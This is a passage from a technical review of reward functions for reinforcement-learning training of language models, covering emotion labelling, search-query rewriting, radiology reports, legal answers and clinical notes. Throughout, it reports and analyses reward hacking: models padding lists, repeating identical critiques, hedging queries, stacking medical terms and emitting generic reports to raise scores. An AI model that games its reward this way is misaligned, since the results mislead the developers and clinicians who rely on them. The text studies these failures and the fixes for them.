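| angry, furious, irritated, annoyed | anger | 0.67 |
| angry, furious, sad | anger, sadness | 1.00 |
| angry, sad, afraid, surprised | anger, sadness, fear, surprise | 0.67 |

Adding a synonym of a word already listed does not lower the score, but adding a word from a new group lowers precision if the word is wrong. By the rule above, at a score of 0.67, adding such a word raises the expected score if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, and a sensible guess about someone's expression can easily be that likely. Even a near-synonym may be worth adding, since the five wheels group words differently and it might gain a match on one of them.

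This reward does not favour the shorter of two answers with equal scores. The team had also removed GRPO's drift penalty because it limited performance, and that penalty might have kept the lists closer to the length the model had learned from imitation.

### Three length penalties

Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by one of three penalties. Let n be the number of emotion words in the answer and k the number in the reference. If n is no larger than k, every penalty equals 1 and has no effect. Otherwise,

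P₁ = 1 / (n − k + 1), P₂ = k / n, P₃ = log k / log n.

For a reference with three words, the penalties take these values:

| Words in the answer | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The penalties count words before merging, so they also count synonyms. This discourages padding, but it discourages adding correct words too. Suppose the reference has three groups and a three-word answer matches two of them, for an F1 of 0.67. Adding a fourth word that matches the third group raises F1 to 0.86, but the penalty reduces the reward to 0.43 under P₁, 0.64 under P₂ and 0.68 under P₃. Only P₃ leaves the reward higher than it was before the fourth word was added, and the increase is slight.

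P₃ is not the loosest of the three penalties for very short references, although Lian and colleagues describe it that way. If the reference has one word, log k is 0, so any longer answer gets no reward under P₃. A two-word answer would keep half its reward under P₁ or P₂.

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. *AffectGPT-RL* gives these scores on 532 test clips, on a scale of 0 to 100:

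| Penalty | Single run | Mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | not given |
| P₃ | 68.05 | 68.00 ± 0.10 |
| P₂ | 67.79 | 68.05 ± 0.33 |
| P₁ | 67.60 | 67.74 ± 0.15 |

The team prefers P₂ and P₃ because P₁ caused "reward degradation", a term they do not define. P₂ and P₃ hardly differ in the repeated runs.

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 62.52. Further imitation training on the same 1,000 clips raised this only to 62.84. Reinforcement learning added nearly six points, and a penalty that removed the padding lowered the score by less than one point. The long lists seem to have been mostly a side effect that the reward did not discourage, rather than the main source of the gain.

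However, the test uses the same F1 metric as the reward, and no human judged the answers. Lian and colleagues report whether each model's lists were overlong but give no word counts, so the size of the original problem is unknown. Some over-listing may also have remained. The version trained with P₃ lost between 0.2 and 1.9 points on four tests of positive or negative sentiment, which the team attributes partly to its use of nuanced emotion words where a simple label would do.

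### Too many critiques, then the same critique repeated

An F1 reward penalises wrong additions somewhat, but a reward based on recall alone does not, because it measures only how much of the reference the text covers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tried both kinds at Alibaba.

The team was training graders to compare two answers, critique them and pick the better one. With only two options, a grader can pick correctly for bad reasons. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong general model, gave flawed critiques in 26% of its correct picks. The team therefore added a reward for agreeing with human-written critiques of the same answers. A separate model extracted the points in both critiques and compared them.

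When the reward was recall, the grader learned to write too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse as its training reward rose. Recall was the more accurate measure of existing critiques. On 49 examples that the team labelled by hand, it was correct 94% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted and compared all the points, while F1 was correct 86% of the time. But recall was a bad training target because the model could increase it by writing more critiques.

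The team switched to F1, which worked until they trained for longer. The grader then began repeating identical critiques, and its responses became far too long. The reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct picks fell.

Repetition should not raise F1 if the comparing model merges identical points, but it can if the model counts each copy as another match. Suppose the human made two points and the grader makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the grader writes the matching point three more times and every copy counts, precision rises to 4/7 and F1 to 0.53. The team gave the critique reward only when F1 was above 0.5, so the copies would be enough to get it. This mechanism is a guess. These runs also used a second trained model to predict the reward where no human critique existed, and the repetition may have exploited that model instead.

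As a repair, the Alibaba team told the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first, but they give no before-and-after figures for this change. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the finished 7-billion-parameter grader scored 0.634, against 0.616 without the critique reward. (Their table prints the first average as 0.648, which does not match the seven scores beside it.)

### Search queries that cover several meanings

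A model can gain matches by hedging even when the reward contains no reference text. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at TikTok that rewrites search queries, using the video a person has just watched to infer what they mean. The reward is roughly the rewritten query's relevance to videos that users clicked divided by its relevance to videos they ignored, as scored by the live search engine's relevance model.

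During a pilot, the rewriter learned to append alternative meanings to queries. For example, it might expand "jaguar" to mention both the car and the animal. The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to videos that shared words with the query, and the clicked videos typically covered more meanings than the ignored ones, so the extra words raised the top of the fraction more than the bottom.

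A length cap made this harder to notice. The system cut every rewrite off at 30 tokens before scoring it, so a model that would have kept going could earn the same reward as one that stopped there. The reward kept improving, but a separate monitor alerted the team by showing a rise in average length and a sharp increase in the share of rewrites that hit the cap.

Wen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by two penalties. For a rewrite of L tokens, the first is (25/L)^0.05 if L is above 25, and 1 otherwise. The second is 0.98 if the token cap cut the rewrite off, and 1 otherwise. A rewrite cut off at the 30-token cap keeps 0.991 × 0.98 = 0.971 of its reward, so the largest deduction is about 3%.

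To test the penalties, the team trained two models on the same week of data.

| | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share cut off by the cap | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Overall reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

A 3% deduction can have a large effect because the system generates 30 rewrites per query and learns from the two best and the two worst. When scores are close, the deduction can change which rewrites those are.

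The team's overall reward figure includes the penalties, and incurring fewer of them would account for nearly all of its 1.3% increase. The relevance figure, which excludes the penalties, also rose, so the shorter rewrites do not seem to have lost anything useful. But more than a third of rewrites still hit the cap.

The team kept the monitor as a condition for deployment. Over the next five months they trained 20 weekly updates and rejected four, three of them because checks on length, cut-offs and word probabilities showed problems that the reward alone would have missed.

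### A capped keyword bonus for radiology reports

HiMed-RL, the method that Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang University present in *Beyond N-grams*, combines word matching with a keyword bonus and a model grader. They used it to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write chest X-ray reports. The reward has three main parts, plus a small check on format:

- a BLEU score against the radiologist's report
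- ROUGE-L plus METEOR (an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms) plus the keyword bonus
- scores from 0 to 1 for accuracy, relevance and completeness, which a general language model assigns after comparing the report with the radiologist's

The keywords come from a fixed list of terms drawn from the US medical licensing exam and a standard radiology vocabulary. The bonus is

min(β × number of different keywords in the report, τ),

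where β is the credit for one keyword and τ is the cap.

The cap limits how many different keywords can earn credit. If β were 0.1 and τ were 0.5, five different keywords would earn the full bonus and a sixth would add nothing. Wang and colleagues introduce the cap to stop the model from earning credit through repetition, but the formula already prevents this by counting each keyword only once.

Below the cap, the model can earn credit for terms unrelated to the patient, because the formula, like DobicVLM's term list, does not compare the keywords with the radiologist's report.

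The overlap scores do little to prevent this. Suppose a report and its reference each have 50 words, and the report's ROUGE-L is 0.27, close to HiMed-RL's result on MIMIC-CXR. Adding one unmatched word lowers ROUGE-L by about 0.003, so even a keyword bonus of 0.01 would outweigh the loss.

The cap is also hard to set. If it is so low that all 16 reports in a GRPO group reach it, the bonus cancels out and gives no training signal. A higher cap rewards the model for listing more terms, whether or not they are the right ones.

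The model grader can penalise invented findings and contradictions, but its weight starts at 0 and rises to 0.9 over the first 9,000 training steps, while the weight of the other parts of the reward falls from 1 to 0.1. Wang and colleagues intended the model being trained to learn basic wording before diagnosis.

They show one report from the early phase that had a high BLEU reward but describes "diffuse interstitial opacities" (hazy patches across the lungs) and also states that the "lungs are clear". They call this reward hacking by stacking medical terms. The report could also be a hedge like TikTok's double-meaning queries, since the two statements give the model two chances to match the reference. But one example isn't enough to rule out ordinary incompetence early in training. A later report, from after the grader's weight in the reward had increased, was coherent and agreed with the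 radiologist's.

The team switched on each part of the reward separately and measured ROUGE-L on the chest X-ray datasets MIMIC-CXR, IU-Xray and CheXpert.

| Parts in use | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | IU-Xray |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.073 |
| BLEU | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.263 |
| ROUGE-L, METEOR and keyword bonus | 0.191 | 0.117 | 0.289 |
| Model grader | 0.101 | 0.125 | 0.288 |
| Everything except the grader | 0.258 | 0.138 | 0.301 |
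| Everything | 0.271 | 0.157 | 0.319 |

ROUGE-L is part of the reward, so higher scores in this table are weak evidence of better reports. The test also doesn't separate the keyword bonus from ROUGE-L and METEOR, so the bonus's own effect is unknown. Oddly, training on BLEU alone gave a higher ROUGE-L on two of the three collections than training on the part of the reward that contains ROUGE-L. Either the keyword bonus or METEOR may have pulled the model away from the reference wording.

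Adding the grader raised ROUGE-L by 0.013 to 0.019. The grader does not compute ROUGE-L, so the reward does not guarantee this increase, but ROUGE-L measures only shared wording.

Better evidence comes from RaTEScore, a metric outside the reward that compares medical entities such as findings and body parts. On MIMIC-CXR, gradually shifting weight to the grader gave 0.544, against 0.525 for fixed equal weights. The strongest competing model, Lingshu-7B, scored 0.532 despite having a higher ROUGE-L than HiMed-RL (0.289 against 0.271). On PadChest, a Spanish collection held out of training, HiMed-RL scored 0.371, about 7% above the next best model's 0.348. The abstract gives the improvement over the second-best model as 12.1%, but that figure matches a comparison with the third-best.

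## Rewards that check extracted findings in radiology reports

Radiology researchers have tried comparing findings instead of matching words. A program extracts the diseases recorded in each report as present or ruled out, and the reward measures how well the generated report agrees with the radiologist's on these findings. "No pneumothorax" and "large pneumothorax" then count as a disagreement, although they share a keyword.

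### Turning a report into marks

The best-known program of this kind is *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020), which labels reports for 14 observations: 12 abnormalities, medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding". It marks each of the first 13 as positive, negative, uncertain or blank (not mentioned in the report). "No Finding" can only be positive or blank.

On 687 reports, CheXbert's average F1 against radiologists' labels was 0.798, compared with 0.805 for one radiologist against another. It scored 0.928 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) but only 0.664 for lung lesions (possible tumours), so a reward built on it is noisier for lesions.

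Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) argued in *RadGraph* that a list of 14 conditions leaves out too much of a report. Their program tags words as anatomy or as an observation that is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. It then links the tagged words with three types of relation. In "mild edema in the left lung", "mild" *modifies* "edema", and "edema" is *located at* "lung". The third relation, *suggestive of*, links an observation to a diagnosis inferred from it.

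The RadGraph program learned from 500 reports that radiologists had annotated by hand. It scored an F1 of 0.82 for relations on new reports from the same hospital and 0.73 on reports from another. Two radiologists agreed with each other at 0.947 and 0.745 on the same reports, so much of the difficulty at the second hospital seems to lie in the reports. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) then used RadGraph as a reward, and reported improvements of up to 14.2% and 25.3% on measures of factual correctness and completeness.

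Suppose the radiologist wrote "Large left pneumothorax. Small pleural effusion." A model writes the same two sentences and adds "Mild cardiomegaly." Two of its three positive findings are right, so precision is 2/3. It covers both of the radiologist's findings, so recall is 1, and

F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.80.

The table gives this label F1 for five possible reports. The last column gives a simplified RadGraph score, calculated by hand, that compares tagged words and ignores relations.

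| Generated report | Label F1 | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Large left pneumothorax. Small pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly." | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Large left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "Tiny right pneumothorax. Small pleural effusion." | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "Sizeable left pneumothorax with a little pleural fluid." | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "No pneumothorax or pleural effusion." | 0.00 | 0.22 |

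Both scores rank the false all-clear last, which keyword coverage could not do. But the label F1 gives a perfect score to a report that puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side, where a surgeon might then insert a drain. The entity score penalises this error but still ranks that report above the correct paraphrase, because "sizeable", "little" and "fluid" do not match the radiologist's words.

### Entity matches and a contradiction check

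An early system in *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019) took its clinical reward from a rule-based labeller. In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (2020), Miura, Zhang and colleagues wanted a method that did not depend on rules written for chest X-rays. Their simplest reward is an F1 score that compares the names of diseases and body parts in the generated report with those in the reference report.

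That reward still ignores negation. In the paper's example, the model describes a left pleural effusion that the radiologist had ruled out. "Pleural" and "effusion" appear in both reports, so they count as matches and account for the entire score of 33.3 out of 100.

Miura and colleagues therefore added a contradiction check. For each disease or body part, a program takes the sentence that contains it and finds the most similar sentence in the other report. A separate model then classifies whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. In the example, it finds a contradiction, so both words lose their credit. The model classified 77.8% of test pairs from radiology reports correctly.

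The team combined these rewards with BERTScore and a small amount of imitation. They then used CheXbert to score the reports on five common findings in MIMIC-CXR.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| BERTScore reward | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 |
| BERTScore and entity rewards | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 |
| The same, with the contradiction check | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 |

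The last two models have the same F1 but make different mistakes. Without the contradiction check, more than half of the model's positive findings do not appear in the radiologist's report. Adding the check reduces these false positives, but the model misses more disease. Which model is better depends on whether a missed effusion or a false alarm does more harm, which F1 does not measure.

Miura and colleagues report a gain of 22.1 points in F1 over an older system that used a different network. With their own network, training with rewards gained 12.0 points over imitation, and 10.2 of those came with BERTScore alone. Two radiologists compared 100 pairs of reports. They preferred the new system in 36.5% of judgements and the older one in 12.0%, and saw no difference in the rest. The new system in this comparison was trained with BERTScore as its only reward, so the study has no human evidence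 for the entity rewards.

The model trained with the contradiction check also dropped expressions of uncertainty. Where a radiologist had written that mild edema "cannot be excluded", it wrote "There is mild pulmonary edema".

### Adding several checks together

Since each extractor has its own blind spots, later systems often combine them. Zhang, Malon and colleagues (2025), in *EditGRPO*, used

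R = RadGraph F1 + CheXbert micro-F1 + RaTEScore.

Micro-F1 pools the counts for all 14 CheXbert labels before computing one score, so common findings dominate. Macro-F1 averages the labels' separate scores, which gives a rare finding such as fracture as much weight as a common one such as effusion.

GRPO with this reward failed when applied directly to a general model with 3 billion parameters. The model began producing generic reports of normal findings and reached a CheXbert micro-F1 of 0.138, compared with 0.514 for imitation. Zhang and colleagues explain that normal X-rays far outnumber abnormal ones, so a generic normal report is often right. Once every report in a group is the same, they all receive the same reward and training stalls.

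Their fix starts with imitation learning, and then a program edits half of the generated reports in each group. It swaps in the radiologist's sentence where a generated one conflicts with the radiologist's report, replaces or deletes sentences with invented findings, and adds sentences for missing findings. The edited reports usually score higher than the originals, so scores within the group differ again and the model can learn from the difference. The team also stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation.

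| Training on MIMIC-CXR | CheXbert micro-F1 | RadGraph F1 | RaTEScore | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.514 | 0.294 | 0.543 | 0.358 |
| Imitation, then ordinary GRPO | 0.478 | 0.296 | 0.541 | 0.350 |
| The same, without the division | 0.547 | 0.296 | 0.546 | 0.363 |
| The same, with edits | 0.559 | 0.284 | 0.571 | 0.383 |

GREEN is the most informative score because it was not part of the reward. It weighs matched findings against clinically significant errors, including errors of location and severity, and it rose by 0.025. RadGraph F1 fell even though it was one of the three scores in the reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the metric's sensitivity to exact wording, since imitation favours exact wording. That is plausible, and it means a developer could not use RadGraph alone to tell a rephrased report from a worse one. No radiologist rated the reports.

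Experts did rate reports from ARIVE, a more recent system that inspects regions of the X-ray one at a time before writing (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*). Its rewards include CheXbert and RadGraph scores, with extra weight for rare findings. This stage of training raised CheXbert macro-F1 from 0.410 to 0.437 and GREEN from 0.320 to 0.360. ARIVE then scored highest of seven models on all seven clinical measures, but the team says that in blinded expert grading its reports were only "competitive" with those of leading models.

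*SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde et al., 2026) uses the extractors only for testing, not in the reward. Its reward turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and compares the two reports as unordered sets of sentences. The version based on Chamfer distance averages how far each sentence is from its nearest counterpart in the other report. The version based on Hausdorff distance uses only the distance for the worst-matched sentence.

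Suppose a generated report repeats all four of the radiologist's sentences and adds a false fifth sentence, which is 0.3 away from the nearest of the four. The Chamfer distance is ½ × (0.3/5 + 0) = 0.03 and the Hausdorff distance is 0.3, so the Hausdorff penalty for this one invented finding is ten times as large. The larger penalty only helps if the encoder places false sentences far from true ones, and the team used a general-purpose encoder that they did not train on radiology.

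On MIMIC-CXR, averaged over three models, the Hausdorff reward raised CheXbert F1 from 0.495 to 0.515 and RadGraph F1 from 0.202 to 0.219. Rewarding only correct formatting gave 0.500 and 0.203. The Hausdorff gains are modest, but the reward used neither CheXbert nor RadGraph. The two extractors do not always agree. On another collection, ReXGradient, the Chamfer reward raised the smallest model's CheXbert F1 from 0.705 to 0.734 but lowered its RadGraph F1 from 0.247 to 0.224.

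### What a correct mark can hide

Severity is the most obvious gap in a label reward, since a trace of fluid and a large volume are both labelled positive for effusion. RadGraph tags "small" and "large", but a reward based on it penalises confusing them no more than any other mismatched word.

To make dangerous errors count more, *RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) gives larger weights to conditions such as pneumothorax. For each condition c, the reward for the impression adds the weight w_c if the model correctly reports it and subtracts w_c if the model misses or invents it. The weight depends only on the condition, so a tiny pneumothorax counts as much as a life-threatening one.

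The weights also don't affect how probable a condition must be before reporting it is the better choice. If the patient has the condition with probability p, reporting it earns w_c(2p − 1) on average, and leaving it out earns −w_c p. Reporting is better whenever p is above 1/3, whatever the weight, because w_c multiplies both rewards. A heavier weight on pneumothorax makes training concentrate on it, but does not lower the probability at which the best policy reports it. Lowering that threshold would require a larger penalty for missing a condition than for inventing one.

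In their tests, adding the severity reward to a basic reward lowered F1 from 0.368 to 0.359. F1 reached 0.394 only when the severity reward was combined with a consistency reward, which gives 1 point if every disease in the impression also appears in the findings. An impression that names no disease automatically gets the point.

Other errors do not change CheXbert's labels. It has no label for free air under the diaphragm, which can mean a perforated bowel, and it marks devices as positive whether a breathing tube is in the right place or the wrong one. RadGraph covers a wider vocabulary, but Jain and colleagues did not design it for the sections on the patient's history and earlier scans.

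Errors in the reference report are worse, because the reward trains the model to reproduce them. If the radiologist overlooked a nodule and the model correctly reports it, the finding counts as a false positive, and training makes the model less likely to mention the next one. The F1 score is computed from the findings extracted from the two reports, without the X-ray, so it can't detect the radiologist's mistake.

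### Judging a sentence from a checklist

CheXbert marks a finding as negative if the report rules it out and blank if the report doesn't mention it, but an F1 score over positive findings treats the two the same. The difference matters to the treating doctor, because "no pleural effusion" means that someone looked, while silence may mean that nobody did. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters when one model uses another's output as evidence, in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*.

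The system is meant to check sentences in radiology reports, not write them. A checklist model receives an X-ray and marks each of 12 possible findings as present or absent, with a short note. It never receives the sentence being checked. A second model receives the checklist and the sentence, but not the X-ray, and decides whether the checklist supports the sentence. The reward is 1 if this verdict agrees with a label extracted from the original report, and 0 otherwise. GRPO trains only the checklist model, using 16 checklists per image.

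A checker could look accurate by accepting everything, since most sentences in real reports are true. The team therefore tested each sentence on a matched pair of X-rays, whose labels agree on 11 findings and differ on the one that the sentence describes. "No pleural effusion" is then right for one patient and wrong for the other. The score is the Youden index,

Y = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

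where sensitivity is the share of sentences accepted on the image they fit, and specificity is the share rejected on the image they do not fit.

A model that ignores the image writes the same checklist for both patients, so the checker gives the same verdict on both. If the checker accepts a fraction a of the sentences, sensitivity is a and specificity is 1 − a, so Y is zero for any a. The checklist still receives half of the training reward because one of the two verdicts is correct.

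### Learning the form before the findings

In the first design, a checklist that broke the required format received no reward. Over 70 training steps, the share of invalid checklists fell from 8.4% to 0.4%, and the model went from listing an average of 10.4 of the 12 findings to listing all 12. The number it marked as present stayed between 4.6 and 4.9, and Y did not detectably change.

At the start of training, the rewards in 17% of groups differed only because some checklists were invalid, so training on those groups could only teach the model the format. The model learned the format and its checklists looked more thorough, but its ability to read the X-rays did not change.

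Vosoughi and colleagues then had a program repair each checklist before the checker received it. The program also put the findings in a fixed order and marked every unmentioned finding as absent. With repair alone, another 60 steps again produced no detectable change in Y. The findings started to change only after the team raised the learning rate tenfold, so the format reward was probably not the sole obstacle.

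### The held-out result

The team trained three new models with this method and tested them on 273 pairs from patients the models had not seen. Three checkers judged the same saved checklists: the one that supplied the reward, a medical model called MedGemma that was not used in training, and a simple rule that compares the sentence with the relevant mark. A false alarm occurs when a sentence is rejected on the image it fits.

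| Checker | Y before training | Gain in Y | Change in false alarms | Upper bound on that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 3.3% | +12.6 | −2.7 | +1.9 |
| Independent (MedGemma) | 2.2% | +11.8 | +3.4 | +8.8 |
| Training checker | 4.0% | +6.6 | +6.8 | +11.2 |

(Changes are in percentage points, averaged over the three models.)

The team set its criteria for success before looking at any of these checklists. The gain had to be at least 5 points and clearly above zero on both checkers not used in training, and the upper bound on the rise in false alarms had to stay within 5 points. The gains met the standard, but the false-alarm test failed because the independent checker's upper bound was 8.8. The experiment therefore could not rule out an excessive rise in false alarms, though it did not prove that one occurred.

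The gains are real but start from almost zero. Under the rule, Y ended near 16%, whereas a checklist copied from the labels would score 100%. The team also gave the training checker's underlying model the sentence before the image and let it reason before answering. This approach reached 16.1%, with false alarms on 18.6% of sentences. Under the same checker, the trained checklists reached 10.6%, with false alarms on 55.9%.

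Learning was also uneven across findings. On the validation pairs, the trained models marked effusion on 67% of the images that had it, up from 7%, but also on 47% of those that did not, up from 1%. Pneumothorax hardly changed because only 2% to 4% of its groups in the reward logs contained any difference in reward, compared with more than 40% for effusion and edema.

Reinforcement learning may not have been the best method. The team also trained the model to imitate checklists made directly from the labels. At first, the model marked nothing as present on about nine in ten images. After the team gave positive marks more weight, imitation gained 15.1 points under the rule on the validation pairs, compared with 9.7 for an earlier reinforcement learning run. Each figure comes from a single run.

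### Silence and stated absence

Because the repair program entered unmentioned findings as absent, the model could leave them out without penalty. The three trained models listed 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 findings on average. A different base model trained with the same recipe listed exactly one finding per image, the one it marked as present, and its gain in Y was too small to distinguish from zero.

The held-out test used the checklists as the models had written them, with the blanks left in. In one example, the checklist had a single entry, for a widened heart outline, and a general remark that no other abnormality was visible. Both checking models rejected the true sentence "No pleural effusions" because the checklist did not mention effusion. Both accepted it after the program added an entry marking effusion as absent.

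Switching every checklist to the training format changed how much improvement each checker measured.

| Gain in Y from training, in points | As written | Training format |
|---|---|---|
| Training checker, validation pairs | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Independent checker, validation pairs | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Training checker, held-out pairs | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| Independent checker, held-out pairs | 12.5 | 9.6 |

(The held-out rows use 270 pairs, so they differ slightly from the results above.)

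On the validation pairs, neither checker's change is large enough to rule out chance, but the two changes differ by 6.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5), a comparison the team had planned in advance. In a further analysis, most of the difference came from the entered absences rather than the fixed order. A developer who used only the training format would see about twice as much improvement with the training checker as with MedGemma, whereas MedGemma shows more improvement when the checklists are used as written.

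The team gave the same checklists to six more models to find out how much checkers differ. The table shows how often each accepted a denial such as "no pleural effusion" when the checklist did not mention the finding.

| Checking model | True denial, as written | True denial, absences entered | False denial, as written | False denial, absences entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1% | 80% | 1% | 75% |
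| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40% | 99% | 44% | 96% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45% | 97% | 49% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 99% | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (training checker) | 64% | 99% | 66% | 97% |
| MedGemma-4B (independent) | 79% | 99% | 72% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91% | 100% | 80% | 97% |
| Phi-4-mini | 97% | 99% | 84% | 97% |

The models accept anywhere from almost none to almost all true denials, and their size does not predict how many. The three Gemma-3 models, in order of size, accepted 1%, 91% and 56%.

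Recording omitted findings as absent brings the checkers' results closer together, but only because the checkers then accept nearly all denials, true and false. If the checklist omits an effusion that the patient has, the program records it as absent, and the checker approves a report that wrongly denies it. Treating omitted findings as unknown instead causes false alarms, and neither rule can recover findings that the checklist model failed to record.

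The team told the checkers explicitly that an unlisted finding is absent. The training checker partly followed this instruction, but MedGemma showed no detectable response, and the gap between them on the validation pairs was still 7.4 points. The problem may be narrower than the table suggests, because the team found no comparable gap in a similar test with everyday photographs and statements about single objects. However, the checklist models in that test were right about the object on roughly 95% of images, which left little room for a gap.

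The remaining option was to penalise omissions. In three further runs, the team subtracted from the reward 0.25 times the share of findings left out, so a checklist missing three of the 12 lost about 0.06. Every validation checklist then listed all 12 findings. The training checker's rise in false alarms was 5.5 points smaller, but no checker showed a better Y than in the runs without the penalty. One of the new models filled in the extra findings poorly. On images where the report correctly ruled a finding out, it marked that finding as present 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the matching model trained without the penalty.

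## Similarity scores and claim checks for legal answers and clinical notes

Rewards based on extracted findings suit chest X-rays because a short list of conditions covers much of what the treating doctor needs to know. No such list exists for legal questions or for notes of a doctor's appointment, so developers in these fields have tried two other ways to reward meaning. Some use embeddings to compare the whole text with a reference answer, and others split the text into single claims and check each one.

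An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, like the sentence vectors that Gulluk and colleagues compared for radiology reports. The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. This score is cheap to compute and gives credit for paraphrases, unlike ROUGE. But a sentence and its negation are about the same subject, so their embeddings can also be close together.

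### Similarity as a reward for Thai legal answers

In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025), Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues trained three models with 7 billion parameters each. A prompt contains a legal question and about ten sections of law that a search program retrieved. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a list of the sections it relies on. GRPO compares ten such outputs per question, using a reward with four parts:

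- up to 1 point for the required format
- 0.5 points if every cited section was in the prompt
- up to 1 point for the F1 score between the cited sections and the correct ones
- up to 1 point for similarity between the answer and a reference answer, computed with an embedding model called BGE-M3

The citation parts depend on the earlier checks. A model that cites two correct sections and one that was not in the prompt gets no credit for the correct ones.

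The team also trained versions that replaced the similarity score with grades from a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. This judge graded how much of the reference the answer covered (0, 0.5 or 1) and added a point if the answer did not contradict the reference. Training with the judge took 264 GPU-hours and cost about $216 per model, compared with 104 GPU-hours and $85 with the similarity score.

GPT-4o then scored the finished models for coverage and consistency (the absence of contradictions). The table averages the results over the three models.

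| Test set | Training | Citation F1 | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General law | None | 0.400 | 0.568 | 0.840 |
| General law | Imitation | 0.568 | 0.599 | 0.843 |
| General law | GRPO with similarity | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| General law | GRPO with judge | 0.684 | 0.670 | 0.878 |
| Tax | None | 0.174 | 0.334 | 0.553 |
| Tax | Imitation | 0.103 | 0.292 | 0.551 |
| Tax | GRPO with similarity | 0.205 | 0.310 | 0.553 |
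| Tax | GRPO with judge | 0.193 | 0.347 | 0.569 |

On general law, the similarity reward raised coverage by 17 points, compared with 10 for the judge, even though the judge rewards coverage directly. This may be because the judge grades coverage on three levels, so many of the ten answers tie, while similarity scores almost always differ. The similarity reward raised consistency by only 1 point on average, and one model's consistency fell from 0.840 to 0.823. This is expected from a score that measures subject matter better than it detects contradictions.

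The answer reward also improved citations. One model trained without it reached a citation F1 of 0.670, compared with 0.702 with the similarity reward, and its coverage ended slightly lower than it started. Adding the similarity and judge rewards together worked worse than using either alone, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute to poor balance between them.

The tax questions come from official rulings of the Thai Revenue Department. Their reference answers average 606 characters and draw on an average of 2.62 sections of law, compared with 75 characters and one section for the general set. Similarity training lowered average coverage on the tax questions, mostly because one model fell from 0.337 to 0.250. These differences are uncertain because the team trained each version only once, and repeated sampling from the same model could shift a score by several points.

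All the training questions came from the general set, so the tax results measure how well the models transfer to harder questions. To test whether similarity would be a good reward for tax questions, Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared similarity with the coverage and consistency scores on both sets. On general law, answers closer to the reference tended to be better. On tax, the correlation was negligible, and good and bad answers had largely overlapping similarity scores. They show this in plots and give no correlation coefficients.

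A likely explanation is that a wrong answer about a tax exemption uses almost the same statutes and vocabulary as a right one. The conclusion may take up only a few words of a long answer, so reversing it barely changes the embedding. The team reports its judges' accuracy only for general law, so noise in the judge's scores may also have hidden some of the correlation.

### Checking a clinical note against the conversation

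A single score for a whole answer can hide one dangerous mistake. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) gives the example of whether people with asthma can safely take propranolol, a heart drug that can narrow the airways. An answer might describe the drug correctly in five sentences and wrongly say in the sixth that it is safe for these patients. Checking each claim separately can catch that error.

In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way at Oracle. The model turns a doctor-patient conversation into a note with four sections: the patient's account, the objective findings, the assessment and the plan. The reward comes from DocLens, an existing evaluation tool that needs no human-written note for comparison.

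Before training, GPT-4o lists the separate factual claims in each conversation, and the team saves this list. During training, the policy writes three notes per conversation, and GPT-4o lists the claims in each note. *Claim recall* is the share of the conversation's claims that follow from the note. *Claim precision* is the share of the note's claims that follow from the conversation. The reward is ten times the F1 score of claim recall and claim precision.

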